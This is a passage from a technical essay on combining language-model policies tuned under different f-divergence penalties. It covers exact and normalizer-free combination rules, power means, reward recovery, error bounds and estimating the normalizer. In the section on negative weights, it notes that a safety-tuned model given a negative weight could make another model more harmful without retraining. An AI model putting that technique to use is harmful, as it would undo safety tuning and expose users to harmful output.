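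A routine without that check might happen to find the right answer here, but it fails when the policies disagree more sharply. With π_1 = (0.79, 0.01, 0.2) and π_2 = (0.01, 0.79, 0.2), the lower end is −19.25 and the correct Z is about −0.79. The total at the first midpoint is below one, so the routine discards the half that contains the answer. It then converges to −19.25, where the third response has a negative probability.

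The remedy is to keep Z above max s − c, where c is the ceiling of f', by starting the search from the higher of the two lower limits. For forward KL, c is 0, so the interval in the original example runs from −1 to 0, excluding −1. The first midpoint, −0.5, gives a total of 0.848, so Z must be lower. The next, −0.75, gives 1.321, so Z must be higher, and −0.625 gives 1.015. Twenty steps locate Z to within a millionth.

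Each step adds up the probabilities of all the responses. This is easy for a short list, such as the options in a multiple-choice question. For free text, Shi and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to compute Z exactly, because the sum covers every possible output.

### The rule as a generalized mean

A quasi-arithmetic mean, which has a long history outside language modeling, applies a function to several numbers, averages the results and applies the inverse function. If we ignore Z, the exact rule takes the quasi-arithmetic mean of the probability ratios, with f' as the function, and multiplies it by π_ref.

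For the α-divergences, π_ref then cancels, and the result is

(Σ w_i π_i^(−α))^(−1/α).

This is the power mean of order −α. Reverse KL has order 0, which gives the geometric mean, and forward KL has order −1, which gives the harmonic mean. Jensen-Shannon also gives a quasi-arithmetic mean, but it isn't a power mean, and π_ref doesn't cancel from it.

*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews power means as a way to combine probability distributions. By a classical inequality, the power mean rises with its order unless all the numbers are equal. For the ratios 1.75 and 0.25, the ordinary average is 1, the geometric mean is 0.661, the power mean of order −0.5 is 0.527 and the harmonic mean is 0.438. The Jensen-Shannon mean is 0.555. Lower orders depend more on the smallest number, which is why the paper describes them as more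 pessimistic.

With more extreme ratios, one policy can almost rule out a response on its own. Suppose one policy makes a response a thousand times less likely than the reference does, while another makes it ten times more likely. With equal weights and before any adjustment for Z, the geometric mean of the ratios is 0.1 and the harmonic mean is about 0.002. If the second policy instead made the response a thousand times more likely, the geometric mean would rise to 1, but the harmonic mean would stay at about 0.002 because the forward-KL link function is bounded above but not below. If a policy tuned for harmlessness has nearly eliminated a response, a policy tuned for helpfulness can therefore do little to restore it.

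Power means also arise when language models are combined without a reference policy. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of α-divergences to the models being combined is a normalized power mean. Their formulas resemble those above because their family includes the geometric and harmonic means. However, their divergence measures the distance from the combined distribution to each model, whereas the penalty in tuning measures the distance from each tuned policy to the reference policy.

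Dividing by the total gives the same result as the exact rule for the geometric mean, but not for the harmonic mean. In the example, it gives the third response a probability of 0.364, compared with 0.521 under the exact forward-KL rule. Normalizing the harmonic mean in the forward-KL formula this way therefore gives the optimal solution to a different problem.

Razafindralambo and colleagues raise another possible concern about negative orders. They judge a combined distribution by its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual outcome. They prove that, for equal weights and orders from 0 to 1, the combined log-likelihood is at least the average of the individual log-likelihoods for every outcome. This guarantee fails for negative orders, particularly where the distributions disagree.

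Their theorem covers power means divided by their total, but the exact forward-KL rule can have the same weakness. In the example, it gives the first response probability 0.240, below 0.265, the geometric mean of that response's two base probabilities. If the first response occurred, the combined policy would have predicted it worse than the base policies did on average. This would be a serious flaw in a forecasting method but isn't one here, because the aim is to maximize a reward minus a penalty, and the optimum under forward KL gives that response less probability.

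### A link to opinion pooling

The closest earlier counterpart of the full rule, including Z, comes from research on combining forecasts. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, give the example of three weather models that put the probability of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. Averaging the probabilities gives 35%, while averaging on a logarithmic scale and normalizing gives about 31%. They conclude that which method suits a forecaster depends on how the forecaster is paid.

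A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome, and it is proper if an honest forecast maximizes the expected payment. Every proper scoring rule corresponds to a strictly convex function G(p), the expected payment to a forecaster who honestly reports the distribution p. Neyman and Roughgarden match each scoring rule with the pooled forecast p* that satisfies

g(p*) = Σ w_i g(p_i),

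where g is the gradient of G. The two sides need to agree only up to a constant added to every coordinate. They call this quasi-arithmetic pooling.

The exact rule for language models comes from choosing G(p) = D_f(p, π_ref). The coordinate of g for a response y is then f'(p(y)/π_ref(y)). The base policies are the experts, the responses are the outcomes, and Z is the constant. This also gives another reason why the reference policy cancels under reverse KL. In that case, G is the average of log p(y) under p minus the average of log π_ref(y) under p. The π_ref term is linear in p, so it adds the same fixed vector to both sides of the equation.

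Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the pooled forecast is unique if it exists, and that it exists for all forecasts and weights exactly when the possible values of g form a convex set. With a barrier function and a finite list of responses, this condition holds because every list of rewards has a best policy whose implied rewards match it. Chi-squared also satisfies the condition and gives a plain average of the probabilities, but that average may not be the best policy when some probabilities are zero.

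Their work also leads to a simple expression for how much a policy loses. The Bregman divergence of G is

D_G(p‖q) = G(p) − G(q) − Σ g_y(q) · (p(y) − q(y)),

where the sum runs over the responses y. It measures how far G(p) lies above the tangent plane to G at q. Substituting the implied reward of π_i into its original objective shows that any policy p scores exactly β · D_G(p‖π_i) below π_i. Since the weights sum to one, p's score on the mixed objective is the weighted average of the best individual scores minus β · Σ w_i D_G(p‖π_i). The best policy for the mixed reward must therefore minimize the weighted sum of Bregman divergences, and Neyman and Roughgarden prove that quasi-arithmetic pooling does exactly this.

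Under reverse KL, D_G(p‖π_i) is KL(p‖π_i). Under forward KL, it is the average of t − 1 − log t over responses drawn from π_ref, where t = p(y)/π_i(y). The minimum of the weighted sum, multiplied by β, is the loss from serving both objectives with one policy. In the three-response example, this loss is 0.316β under reverse KL and 0.504β under forward KL. No combination method can avoid it, because it comes from the conflict between the two rewards.

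The connection could also help developers learn the weights instead of asking users for them. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that, for any fixed outcome, the score of the pooled forecast is a concave function of the weights. Under reverse KL, this score is the logarithm of the probability ratio. A developer with a set of good responses could therefore search for the weights that make those responses most likely without getting stuck at a local maximum. For other divergences, concavity holds for the score derived from that divergence, which generally differs from log-likelihood.

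### The cost of using the wrong rule

The geometric mixture is easy to compute, so a developer might use it without checking how the base policies were trained. The three-response example shows how much this can worsen the result. The table gives each combination's improvement over the reference policy on the true objective, with β = 1. Changing β multiplies every entry by the same factor.

| Penalty used in training | Geometric mixture | Exact forward-KL rule |
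|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | +0.081 | +0.194 |
| Reverse KL | +0.015 | −0.120 |

If the base policies were trained under forward KL, the geometric mixture achieves about 42% of the possible improvement because it moves too little from the reference policy. It raises expected reward by 0.096 over the reference policy at a penalty of 0.015, while the exact rule raises it by 0.413 at a penalty of 0.219. The geometric mixture is still far better than either base policy alone, each of which would score 0.331 below the reference policy on the mixed objective.

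The opposite mistake is worse in this example. If the base policies were trained under reverse KL, the forward-KL rule overestimates the rewards behind them and moves too far from the reference policy. It gains 0.133 in reward but incurs a penalty of 0.253, so the untuned reference policy would have been better. The rows can't be compared with each other, because the same policies imply different rewards under the two penalties. An example with three responses also can't show how large the loss would be for a real language model.

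The documentation may give the wrong direction of KL, as can happen with the K3 estimator. The developer can't infer the direction from the policies, because on a finite list of responses, any policy that gives each response some probability is the best policy for some reward under either penalty. The developer has to check the training code to see which penalty was applied.

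## When rewards can be read back from policies

The exact rule first recovers the reward that each base policy was aligned to. This works only if two rewards always lead to different policies unless they differ by the same constant for every response. Some f-divergences break this requirement because their best policy can assign a response zero probability, and a zero doesn't show how low the response's reward was.

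### The barrier condition

At the optimum, a response with positive probability satisfies R(y) = λ + β f'(u(y)), so its probability determines its reward up to the constant λ. For a response with zero probability, the optimum requires only that giving it a little probability would not help, which means

R(y) ≤ λ + β f'(0).

Ji, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex*, derive the same pair of conditions for next-token probabilities. In the derivation by Wang and colleagues, the gap between the two sides is the extra multiplier that keeps a probability from going negative. This multiplier can differ between responses, and its size can't be determined from the policy.

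Under a barrier function, f' falls to minus infinity at zero, so no finite reward can satisfy the inequality. Under chi-squared, f'(0) is −2, so a response gets zero probability if its reward is low enough. In the earlier example with π_ref = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and rewards of (0, 0, 1), the chi-squared optimum at β = 0.1 gives the third response all the probability. The inequality then requires only that the other two rewards be at most 0, so the policy would be the same if they were −1 or −1,000.

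If we extend the α-divergence formula f'(u) = (1 − u^(−α))/α to negative α, the condition fails because the value at zero is 1/α, which is finite. For example, α = −1 gives u − 1, half the chi-squared link function. Reverse KL, at α = 0, is therefore the last barrier function in the family as α decreases. *Sparsity-Inducing Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2026) uses the divergences with negative α to build training losses whose predictions contain exact zeros. (On that paper's scale, reverse KL is at 1 and the divergences that produce zeros are above 1.) These zeros can be useful in a classifier, but they are a problem for recovering the scores later.

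### An impossibility result

Shi and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that, without a barrier function, no algorithm that uses only the reference policy, the base policies and the weights can combine policies reliably. If f is not a barrier function and there are at least four responses and two objectives, then for any such algorithm and any number C, there are rewards for which the algorithm's output falls at least C short of some other policy, both in expected reward and in reward minus penalty. This happens even though each base policy is optimal for its own reward.

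Their example has four responses, two rewards and no penalty at all (f = 0). The third and fourth responses are compromises, and one is better than the other:

| Response | R_1 | R_2 | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Second | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Worse compromise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better compromise | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The first base policy always gives the first response, and the second always gives the second. Neither policy changes if the third and fourth responses swap rewards, so an algorithm given only the policies must produce the same output in both cases. Its expected reward is at most ¼ in one of them. The best policy gets ½ in both by giving the best response for the mix, which neither base policy ever gives.

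When β is small, chi-squared gives the same result as setting f to zero. With a uniform reference policy, the chi-squared optimum puts all the probability on one response if its reward exceeds every other response's by at least 8β. At β = 0.05 the required gap is 0.4, and every relevant gap in the table is at least 0.5. Averaging the two base policies then gives the first two responses probability 1/2 each. On the mixed objective, this average scores −0.05, the untuned reference policy scores 0.125 and the best policy scores 0.35.

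The general proof adapts the example to any given algorithm. Among the responses other than the first two, it takes the one to which the algorithm gives the least probability and makes that response the best compromise. With N responses, the algorithm gives it a probability of at most 1/(N − 2). The shortfall can exceed any C only because the rewards can be arbitrarily large; with rewards between 0 and 1, it could never be more than 1. It is more informative to measure the shortfall as a fraction of the gap between the best mixed reward and the rest. The algorithm misses at least (N − 3)/(N − 2) of that gap, which is half for four responses and nearly all for a long list.

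One step of the proof is incomplete. To compare the penalties, Shi and colleagues assume the algorithm puts all its probability on a single response, but an algorithm could spread it over several responses and incur a smaller penalty. The theorem still holds because the difference between the two penalties is bounded by a value that does not depend on the rewards, so larger rewards make up for it. Agnihotri and colleagues later restate the theorem and the example for their own setting.

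### Total variation and chi-squared

The theorem guarantees that some rewards make any algorithm fail, but it does not show that combination usually fails. How often it fails differs greatly between the two non-barrier divergences in the earlier table.

Under total variation, the policy preserves almost no information about the rewards. The link function takes only the values −½ and +½, except at the kink at u = 1, where it can take any value in between. The optimality conditions imply that the optimal policy removes every response whose reward is more than β below the highest, gives the freed probability to the best response, and leaves the others at their reference probabilities. With rewards of (0, 0.5, 1), β = 0.7 and the usual π_ref, the optimal policy is (0, 0.4, 0.6). Any reward between 0.3 and 1 for the second response would give the same policy. Apart from exact ties, a base policy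 that gives every response nonzero probability equals the reference policy.

Under chi-squared, a base policy without zeros preserves everything. Its link function is linear, so the exact rule reduces to an average of the probability ratios, Z is zero, and

π*(y) = Σ w_i π_i(y).

The plain average of the base policies is therefore optimal whenever every base policy gives every response some probability. A policy tuned for a single reward meets this condition when no response scores more than 2β below the reference policy's average reward. Shi and colleagues' advice against "non-barrier f-divergences such as total variation and chi-squared" is thus too broad. A developer who tunes under chi-squared with a large enough β gets a simpler combination rule than under reverse KL. However, β is usually small compared with the spread of rewards, so many responses fall below the cutoff.

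### Can a language model output a zero?

The problem may never arise in practice, because language models compute their probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by the total. Its outputs are always positive, so a language model with a softmax would always satisfy the positivity condition. *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (2019) contrasts softmax with sparsemax, which projects the scores onto the set of probability distributions and can produce exact zeros.

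This objection fails for chi-squared, because a tiny probability is no more informative than a zero. A ratio of 0.001 gives an f' of −1.998, and a ratio of a billionth gives −2.000. Both correspond to a reward at the cutoff, even if the true reward is far below it. Because of the softmax, the network can also only approximate the chi-squared optimum, and the size of the tiny probabilities that remain depends on when training stopped.

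Barrier functions make recovery possible in principle by keeping the missing information in small probabilities, but a trained model may not get those probabilities right. In the four-response example, now with reverse KL at β = 0.05, the first base policy should give the better compromise a probability of about 4.5 in 100,000 and the worse one about 2 in a billion. With these values, the geometric mixture puts 99.99% of its probability on the better compromise. But a reinforcement learning run would almost never sample either response, and might leave both at one in a million. The geometric mixture would then split its probability about evenly between them, which is the same failure the theorem describes for chi-squared.

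Sampling methods can also set token probabilities to exactly zero after training. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities reach a total of p. Ji and colleagues show that both amount to maximizing expected score plus entropy over a restricted set of tokens, with all other tokens fixed at zero probability. Under reverse KL, a zero in one base policy has a logarithm of minus infinity, so the combined policy also gives that token zero probability, however little weight the base policy has. A developer can avoid this by combining the full distributions first and then truncating the result.

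### Adding a KL term

There is a way to keep most of what chi-squared offers and still recover the rewards. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, needed it for χPO, a preference-training method that uses chi-squared to limit over-optimization. Since the chi-squared optimum can cut probabilities to zero, they add a reverse-KL term:

f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u, with f'(u) = u + log u.

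The logarithm makes f a barrier function. The inverse of f' is W(exp(v)), where W is the Lambert function, the same one that appears in the rule for the Jeffreys divergence. Huang and colleagues apply it to one reward at a time. Putting it into the exact rule gives the corresponding rule for several base policies, which is a derivation from their formula and not a result in their paper:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · W(exp(Σ w_i (u_i(y) + log u_i(y)) − Z)).

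In the three-response example with two mirror-image base policies, the averaged link values are 0.587 for the first two responses and 1 for the third. A search gives Z ≈ −0.327, and the combined policy is about (0.383, 0.383, 0.234). The third response's probability is between the 0.2 it gets under chi-squared alone and the 0.274 it gets under reverse KL. The chi-squared parts of the two policies cancel in the average because each of the first two responses has ratios of 1.75 and 0.25, which average to 1. The third response's advantage therefore comes only from the logarithms and is the same 0.41β as under reverse KL. Its probability rises less because the combined penalty is about twice as steep near u = 1.

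The inverse is nearly exponential for small ratios, where the logarithm dominates, and nearly linear for large ratios, where u dominates. Huang and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and R_max, the mixed penalty limits the ratio of any response to at most on the order of 1 + R_max/β, while reverse KL allows exp(R_max/β). For the earlier once-in-a-billion response at β = 0.1, the ratio is about 8.8 under the mixed penalty and 22,000 under reverse KL. This tighter bound is the main reason to prefer the mixed penalty when a learned reward model might score rare responses wrongly.

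The guarantees for χPO hold for any positive weight γ ≤ 1 on the KL term, with the link function u + γ log u. Its inverse is γ W(exp(v/γ)/γ). The size of γ matters more for combining policies, because when γ is very small, low rewards cannot be read back from the policy in practice. A response whose reward is β below the point where pure chi-squared would cut it off has a ratio u of roughly exp(−1/γ) when γ is small. This is about 0.00005 at γ = 0.1 and 4 × 10^(−44) at γ = 0.01.

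Software should also avoid computing exp(v) directly, because it overflows in single precision once v exceeds about 88, which corresponds to a ratio of about 84. Whole responses can easily reach such ratios. Solving u + log u = v with Newton's method avoids the overflow.

The mixture is also strongly convex, unlike the standard divergences. Shi and colleagues state their results for "strong-barrier" functions, which are barrier functions that are continuously differentiable and strongly convex on the positive numbers. Strong convexity means that the second derivative f'' never falls below some fixed positive number. But f'' is 1/u for reverse KL and 1/u² for forward KL, and both approach zero as u grows. f'' also approaches zero for the other barrier functions in their list.

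The combination rule still holds despite this mismatch, because the proofs use strong convexity to conclude that f' is increasing and invertible, and strict convexity is enough for that. Only the starting interval for the bisection search also needs f' to have no upper bound, which strong convexity guarantees, so the interval could fail under forward KL. For the mixture, f'' is 1 + 1/u, which is always above 1, so the stated condition and the search interval both hold.

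### How errors in the base policies spread

If a base policy's log-probability for a response is off by a small amount ε, the ratio u changes by a factor of about 1 + ε, and the implied reward changes by about β · u f''(u) · ε. The last two columns show the size of that change as a multiple of βε.

| Divergence | Change in implied reward | At u = 0.01 | At u = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | βε | 1 | 1 |
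| Jensen-Shannon | βε/(1 + u) | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | βε/√u | 10 | 0.1 |
| Forward KL | βε/u | 100 | 0.01 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | βε(1 + u) | 1.01 | 101 |
| Chi-squared | 2βεu | 0.02 | 200 |

The value for chi-squared at u = 0.01 is low because the implied reward hardly depends on the probability near zero, so the low value does not indicate accuracy.

Under forward KL, an error in a policy's probability for a rare response can cause a large error in the implied reward, but it affects the combined policy much less. If a policy should have cut a response to a thousandth of its reference probability but cut it only to a hundredth, the implied reward is wrong by 900β, compared with 2.3β under reverse KL. Suppose this policy is combined with an equally weighted second policy that leaves the response unchanged. Before any adjustment for Z, the error raises the ratio of the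 combined policy's probability to the reference probability from 0.002 to 0.02 under forward KL, and from 0.03 to 0.1 under reverse KL. The response stays rare because the inverse of the link function compresses the same region that the link function stretches. Using forward-KL implied rewards directly, for instance as scores for training another model, is riskier.

Under forward KL, a single policy can still almost rule out a response, and that policy was probably trained on the response least often.

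Shi and colleagues bound the total effect of training error in their Theorem 4, but only for reverse KL. Let p_i be the exact optimum for reward R_i and π_i the policy that training produced. They assume that log p_i and log π_i differ by at most L for every response, and that the forward KL from the reference policy to each of these policies is at most C. The geometric mixture of the π_i then falls short of the best policy by at most 2 exp(C) · L. This shortfall is a KL divergence, so multiplying it by β gives the loss in reward minus penalty.

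They argue that C is small because the penalty and early stopping keep the policies near π_ref. But the training penalty limits reverse KL, and forward KL can stay large even when reverse KL is small, as the runs in *ARMOR* showed. The bound doesn't need C, however. The averaged log-probabilities are off by at most L, and so is the logarithm of the normalizing sum, so the combined log-probabilities are off by at most 2L. The KL divergence is therefore also at most 2L.

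For small errors, the bound can be tightened further. The trained mixture equals the ideal one multiplied by exp(g) and rescaled, where g lies between −L and L. A standard variance argument then limits the KL divergence to L²/2. With L = 0.1 and C = 1, the published bound is 0.54, the simple one 0.2, and the quadratic one 0.005. Shi and colleagues also bound the rise in calibration error, the average gap between a policy's probabilities and the true ones, by 4√(exp(C) · L). For the same L and C, their bound exceeds 1, the largest possible gap. The quadratic bound lowers the limit to 2L, or 0.2.

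Even the improved bounds may be uninformative for long responses. L covers every possible response, including those not seen in training, and small errors accumulate over a response. An error of 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, adds up to 2 over 200 tokens. The quadratic bound on the loss is then 2β, which could exceed the gain from combining the models.

A weaker bound extends to other divergences. If the averaged implied rewards are off by at most δ, then optimizing them loses at most 2δ on the true objective for any f. Under Jensen-Shannon, the link function never amplifies an error in log-probability, so the loss is at most 2βL, as under reverse KL. Under forward KL, the bound is 2β(exp(L) − 1)/u_min, where u_min is the smallest true ratio in any base policy. With L = 0.1 and u_min = 0.001, this is about 210β, which is too large to be useful. The earlier example suggests,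 but does not prove, that the real loss is usually far smaller.

### Base policies trained with different penalties

A developer may want to combine models from different sources, one tuned with reverse KL and another with forward KL. The exact rule extends to this case, since each reward needs only its own link function. If policy i was the optimum for penalty f_i at strength β_i, its implied reward is β_i f_i'(u_i). The best policy for the weighted rewards, under a penalty f at strength β, is

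π*(y) = π_ref(y) · (f')⁻¹((1/β) Σ w_i β_i f_i'(u_i(y)) − Z).

This follows from the single-reward formula that Shi and colleagues prove, although they state the combination rule only for a shared f and β. Each reward is fully recoverable only if its f_i is a barrier function. The penalty f chosen for decoding doesn't have to be one, because the rewards are already known by then. Chi-squared, for example, would work for decoding if negative results were replaced by zero.

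Suppose that, in the three-response example, π_1 comes from reverse KL and π_2 from forward KL, both at the target strength and with equal weights. Decoding gives about (0.209, 0.438, 0.353) under reverse KL and (0.228, 0.396, 0.376) under forward KL. The second response is the most likely in both cases, even though the two policies are mirror images, because the same shift in probability implies a larger difference in reward under forward KL. A developer who assumed reverse KL for both policies would use the geometric mixture, which gives the first two responses equal probability.

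The reference policies can differ as well. Shi and colleagues use this to explain proxy-tuning, which tunes a small model and adds the change in its logits to the logits of a larger, untuned model. In effect, the method recovers a reward by comparing the small model before and after tuning, then applies that reward with the large model as the new reference policy. They extend it to a weighted combination of several small tuned models. The explanation assumes that each tuned model is optimal under reverse KL and that the reward it implies also suits the larger model. Under another divergence, one would have to apply f' and its inverse to the small models' probability ratios before multiplying them by the large model's probabilities, and find Z for the large model.

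## Dropping the normalizer

The exact rule needs the normalizer Z, which depends on a sum over every possible response. MOD, the method from Shi and colleagues, avoids this sum by looking for one good response instead of a distribution to sample from. The formula for finding that response doesn't contain Z.

### A different problem

Shi and colleagues describe the aim of tuning as staying close to the reference policy where it already performs well and seeking higher rewards where it does not. They turn this into a search among the responses whose mixed reward reaches some threshold C:

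maximize π_ref(y) over all responses y with Σ w_i R_i(y) ≥ C.

Their key theorem (Theorem 1, or Theorem 5 in its formal version) gives a solution. For some threshold C, the response with the highest score

π_ref(y) · (f')⁻¹(Σ w_i f'(u_i(y)))

solves this problem. The score is the exact rule with Z set to zero, so we can call it the normalizer-free rule. It gives the generalized means discussed earlier, such as the harmonic mean of the base policies' probabilities under forward KL.

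The new problem is to find a single response, with closeness measured by π_ref(y), so the f-divergence no longer appears in it. The choice of f matters only for recovering the rewards and determining which threshold the answer corresponds to. Simply exchanging the old problem's objective and constraint would instead mean finding, among distributions whose expected reward reaches C, the one with the smallest f-divergence, and the answer would still be the exact rule, with Z included.

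π_ref(y) is an awkward measure of closeness for text because it shrinks as the response gets longer. If each token has a probability of one half, a 10-token response has a probability of about one in a thousand, and a 100-token response about one in 10^30. The search is therefore biased toward short responses. Searching for the most likely response under the exact rule has the same bias, but sampling from the exact rule avoids it.

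### What the proof establishes

For the proof, let R(y) be the mixed reward. Each reward equals β f'(u_i) plus a constant λ_i, so the weighted average of the f'(u_i) is (R(y) − Λ)/β, where Λ = Σ w_i λ_i. The score is therefore π_ref(y) · g(R(y)), where g(t) = (f')⁻¹((t − Λ)/β) is positive and increasing.

Let y' be the response with the highest score, and set C = R(y'). Suppose another response y'' also reached the threshold C and had a higher reference probability. Then g(R(y'')) ≥ g(R(y')) and π_ref(y'') > π_ref(y'), so y'' would have a higher score than y'. This contradicts the choice of y', so y' solves the problem for this C.

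The argument works for any positive, nondecreasing function g, so it covers the exact rule and multiplying π_ref by exp(R). Even a constant g works, so the reference policy's most likely response solves the problem when the threshold is that response's reward. At the other extreme, the response with the highest mixed reward solves it when the threshold is that maximum. The theorem guarantees only that no other response has a higher reference probability and at least the same reward.

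The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer (f')⁻¹ over other increasing functions. Suppose a response is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other response improves on its reward or reference probability without doing worse on the other. An increasing function g that is tiny below this response's reward and almost flat above it would select that response.

The theorem also gives the user no control over the threshold, because C is the reward of whichever response wins. A user who wants a particular minimum could use Proposition 2, which states that the averaged link values rank responses to a prompt by their mixed reward. This ranking doesn't require a normalizer. The user could pick an acceptable response as a benchmark, sample others from the reference policy, and discard any with a lower averaged link value.

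Finally, the result applies only to the top response, and the scores of the other responses may not be useful as probabilities. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that MOD "does not yield a sampling policy", so they cannot measure its KL divergence from the reference policy. Instead, they show example responses as evidence that the output stays close to that policy.

### How the top choice changes

In the three-response example, π_ref is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and two equally weighted base policies assign different probabilities to the first two responses but keep the third at 0.2. The table compares the normalizer-free scores with the exact rule. "Rescaled" means divided by the sum of the three scores.

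| Divergence | Score of first and second, each | Score of third | Third, rescaled | Third, exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.265 | 0.200 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.311 | 0.343 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 0.211 | 0.200 | 0.322 | 0.363 |
| Forward KL | 0.175 | 0.200 | 0.364 | 0.521 |

Under reverse KL, dropping Z changes nothing after rescaling. Under forward KL, the exact and normalizer-free rules both rank the third response highest. Under Jensen-Shannon and the α-divergence, the exact rule ranks the third response highest, but the normalizer-free rule ranks the first two responses highest, in a tie.

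Both choices satisfy the theorem. The first two responses have twice the reference probability of the third but a lower mixed reward. If the threshold is at or below their reward, all three responses qualify and the first two win. If it is above their reward but not above the third's, only the third qualifies.

To decide between them, we can use the original objective to score policies that always give the same response. Always giving the third response scores better than always giving the first by about 0.04β under Jensen-Shannon and 0.015β at α = 0.5, so the exact rule's choice is slightly better here. Under reverse KL, the top response of the geometric mixture is always the best single response by this test, because a policy that always gives y scores R(y) + β log π_ref(y). We can't use the test for forward KL, which assigns an infinite penalty to any policy that gives only one response.

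The direction of the normalizer-free rule's error depends on the divergence. With positive weights, Z is negative whenever the base policies disagree, so the exact rule raises every averaged link value by the same amount before applying (f')⁻¹. Under Jensen-Shannon, forward KL and the α-divergences between them, this increases high probability ratios by a larger factor than low ones. In the forward-KL example, it multiplies the third response's ratio by 2.6 and the other two by only 1.4. Without this adjustment, the normalizer-free rule never chooses a response with a higher mixed reward than the exact rule's top choice, and it may choose one with a lower mixed reward that is more common under π_ref. Under the mixture of chi-squared and KL, it may instead choose a response with a higher mixed reward that is less common under π_ref.

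### What rescaling does

For forward KL and the α-divergences, the rescaled policy is the exact optimum for the same mixed reward, but with penalty strength β/S^α instead of β, where S is the total of the scores over all responses. This is because dividing every ratio u by S multiplies u^(−α), and therefore all differences in implied reward, by S^α. The result follows from the formulas of Shi and colleagues, although they do not derive it.

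In the example, S is 0.55 under forward KL, so rescaling has the same effect as raising the penalty strength from β to 1.82β. At α = 0.5, S is 0.62 and the equivalent strength is 1.27β. At α = 0, which is reverse KL, the strength stays at β. Under Jensen-Shannon, no change in penalty strength has the same effect as rescaling.

A stronger penalty makes the policy more cautious, but the policy can still improve on the reference. On the forward-KL objective with β = 1, the rescaled harmonic mean improves on the reference policy by 0.147, compared with 0.194 for the exact rule and 0.081 for the geometric mixture. But S depends on how much the base policies disagree about a particular prompt, so the penalty's effective strength varies from prompt to prompt and is highest where they disagree most.

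### Negative weights

A user who wants less of some quality can give its reward a negative weight. Shi and colleagues allow this as long as the weights sum to one. They combined a model tuned for better answers with a model tuned for safer ones, using weights from (1, 0) to (5, −4). The harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88. Helpfulness rose from 7.28 to 8.68 at (4, −3), then dropped to 7.49. Averaging the models' parameters with the same weights produced a single repeated word from (3, −2) onward. Shi and colleagues conclude that tuning a model for a reward also teaches it what would lower that reward. The result also suggests that someone with access to a safety-tuned model could use it to make another model more harmful without further training.

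Dropping the normalizer works under reverse KL because a logarithm can take any real value, so every weighted average of link values has an inverse. The link functions of forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and the α-divergences are bounded above. An average with positive weights stays below the bound, but one with negative weights may exceed it, which leaves the normalizer-free score undefined.

The three-response example shows how this can fail. With weights of 2 and −1, the first response has by far the highest mixed reward, since the first policy favors it and the second disfavors it. Under forward KL, its averaged link value is 2.86, above the ceiling of 0. The harmonic formula gives the three responses scores of −0.14, 0.054 and 0.2, so software that didn't check the ceiling would rank the best response last and choose the third. At α = 0.5, the formula squares a negative number and gives the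 first response a positive score. This happens to produce the right choice, but above the ceiling the score falls as the reward rises.

The exact rule still works on a finite list of responses. Any large enough Z brings every averaged link value below the ceiling, and exactly one such Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Here that Z is about 3.29, which gives probabilities of (0.916, 0.037, 0.047).

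The published code of Shi and colleagues fails earlier for forward KL and the α-divergences, because it takes the logarithm of each weight, which is undefined for negative weights. Their test of negative weights therefore almost certainly used the weighted product, which the code applies to both reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon.

### Weights that do not sum to one

The sum of the weights also matters in the normalizer-free rule. Adding c(u − 1) to f leaves the divergence unchanged but shifts the input of (f')⁻¹ by c(Σ w_i − 1). This shift is zero if the weights sum to one. Otherwise, the score depends on an arbitrary choice among equivalent forms of f. In the exact rule, Z absorbs the shift.

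Such weights arise when developers have tuned the base policies at different strengths, as in the earlier case with weights of 1 and 0.5. Applying these weights to the three-response example under forward KL gives the following scores:

| Form of f | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log u | 0.156 | 0.093 | 0.133 |
| −log u + u − 1 | 0.193 | 0.106 | 0.200 |

The two forms describe the same divergence but select different responses. The exact rule gives the third response about 0.59 under both forms. If Z is unavailable, the form with f'(1) = 0 is safer, because a base policy identical to the reference policy then has no effect, whatever its weight.

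### Estimating the normalizer from samples

Instead of dropping Z, a developer could try to estimate it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, estimate a normalizer for a single known reward under a chi-squared penalty. They want to improve on best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one a reward model scores highest. As N grows, best-of-N becomes more likely to return a response that the reward model has overrated.

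With their scaling of chi-squared, the best policy is π_ref(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β). Their algorithm draws N responses from π_ref and finds the λ for which the average of max(0, (r − λ)/β) over these responses is one. It then draws up to N new responses, accepts each with a probability proportional to max(0, (r − λ)/β), and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one extra draw.

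Huang and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and R_max, on the order of R_max/β samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Under reverse KL, the same task can take about exp(R_max/β) samples, which matches the earlier limit on how much the best policy can raise a response's probability.

Their experiments support the method mainly when the reward model is weak. They tested the small language model Phi-3-Mini on grade-school mathematics problems, with up to 8,192 samples per problem. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while their method at its best β raised it by 0.9%, about the size of the margin of error. With the other three reward models, the two methods were within about 1.5 points of each other.

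The same idea carries over to several base policies, although Huang and colleagues do not consider that case. The exact rule requires

E_ref[(f')⁻¹(Σ w_i f'(u_i(y)) − Z)] = 1,

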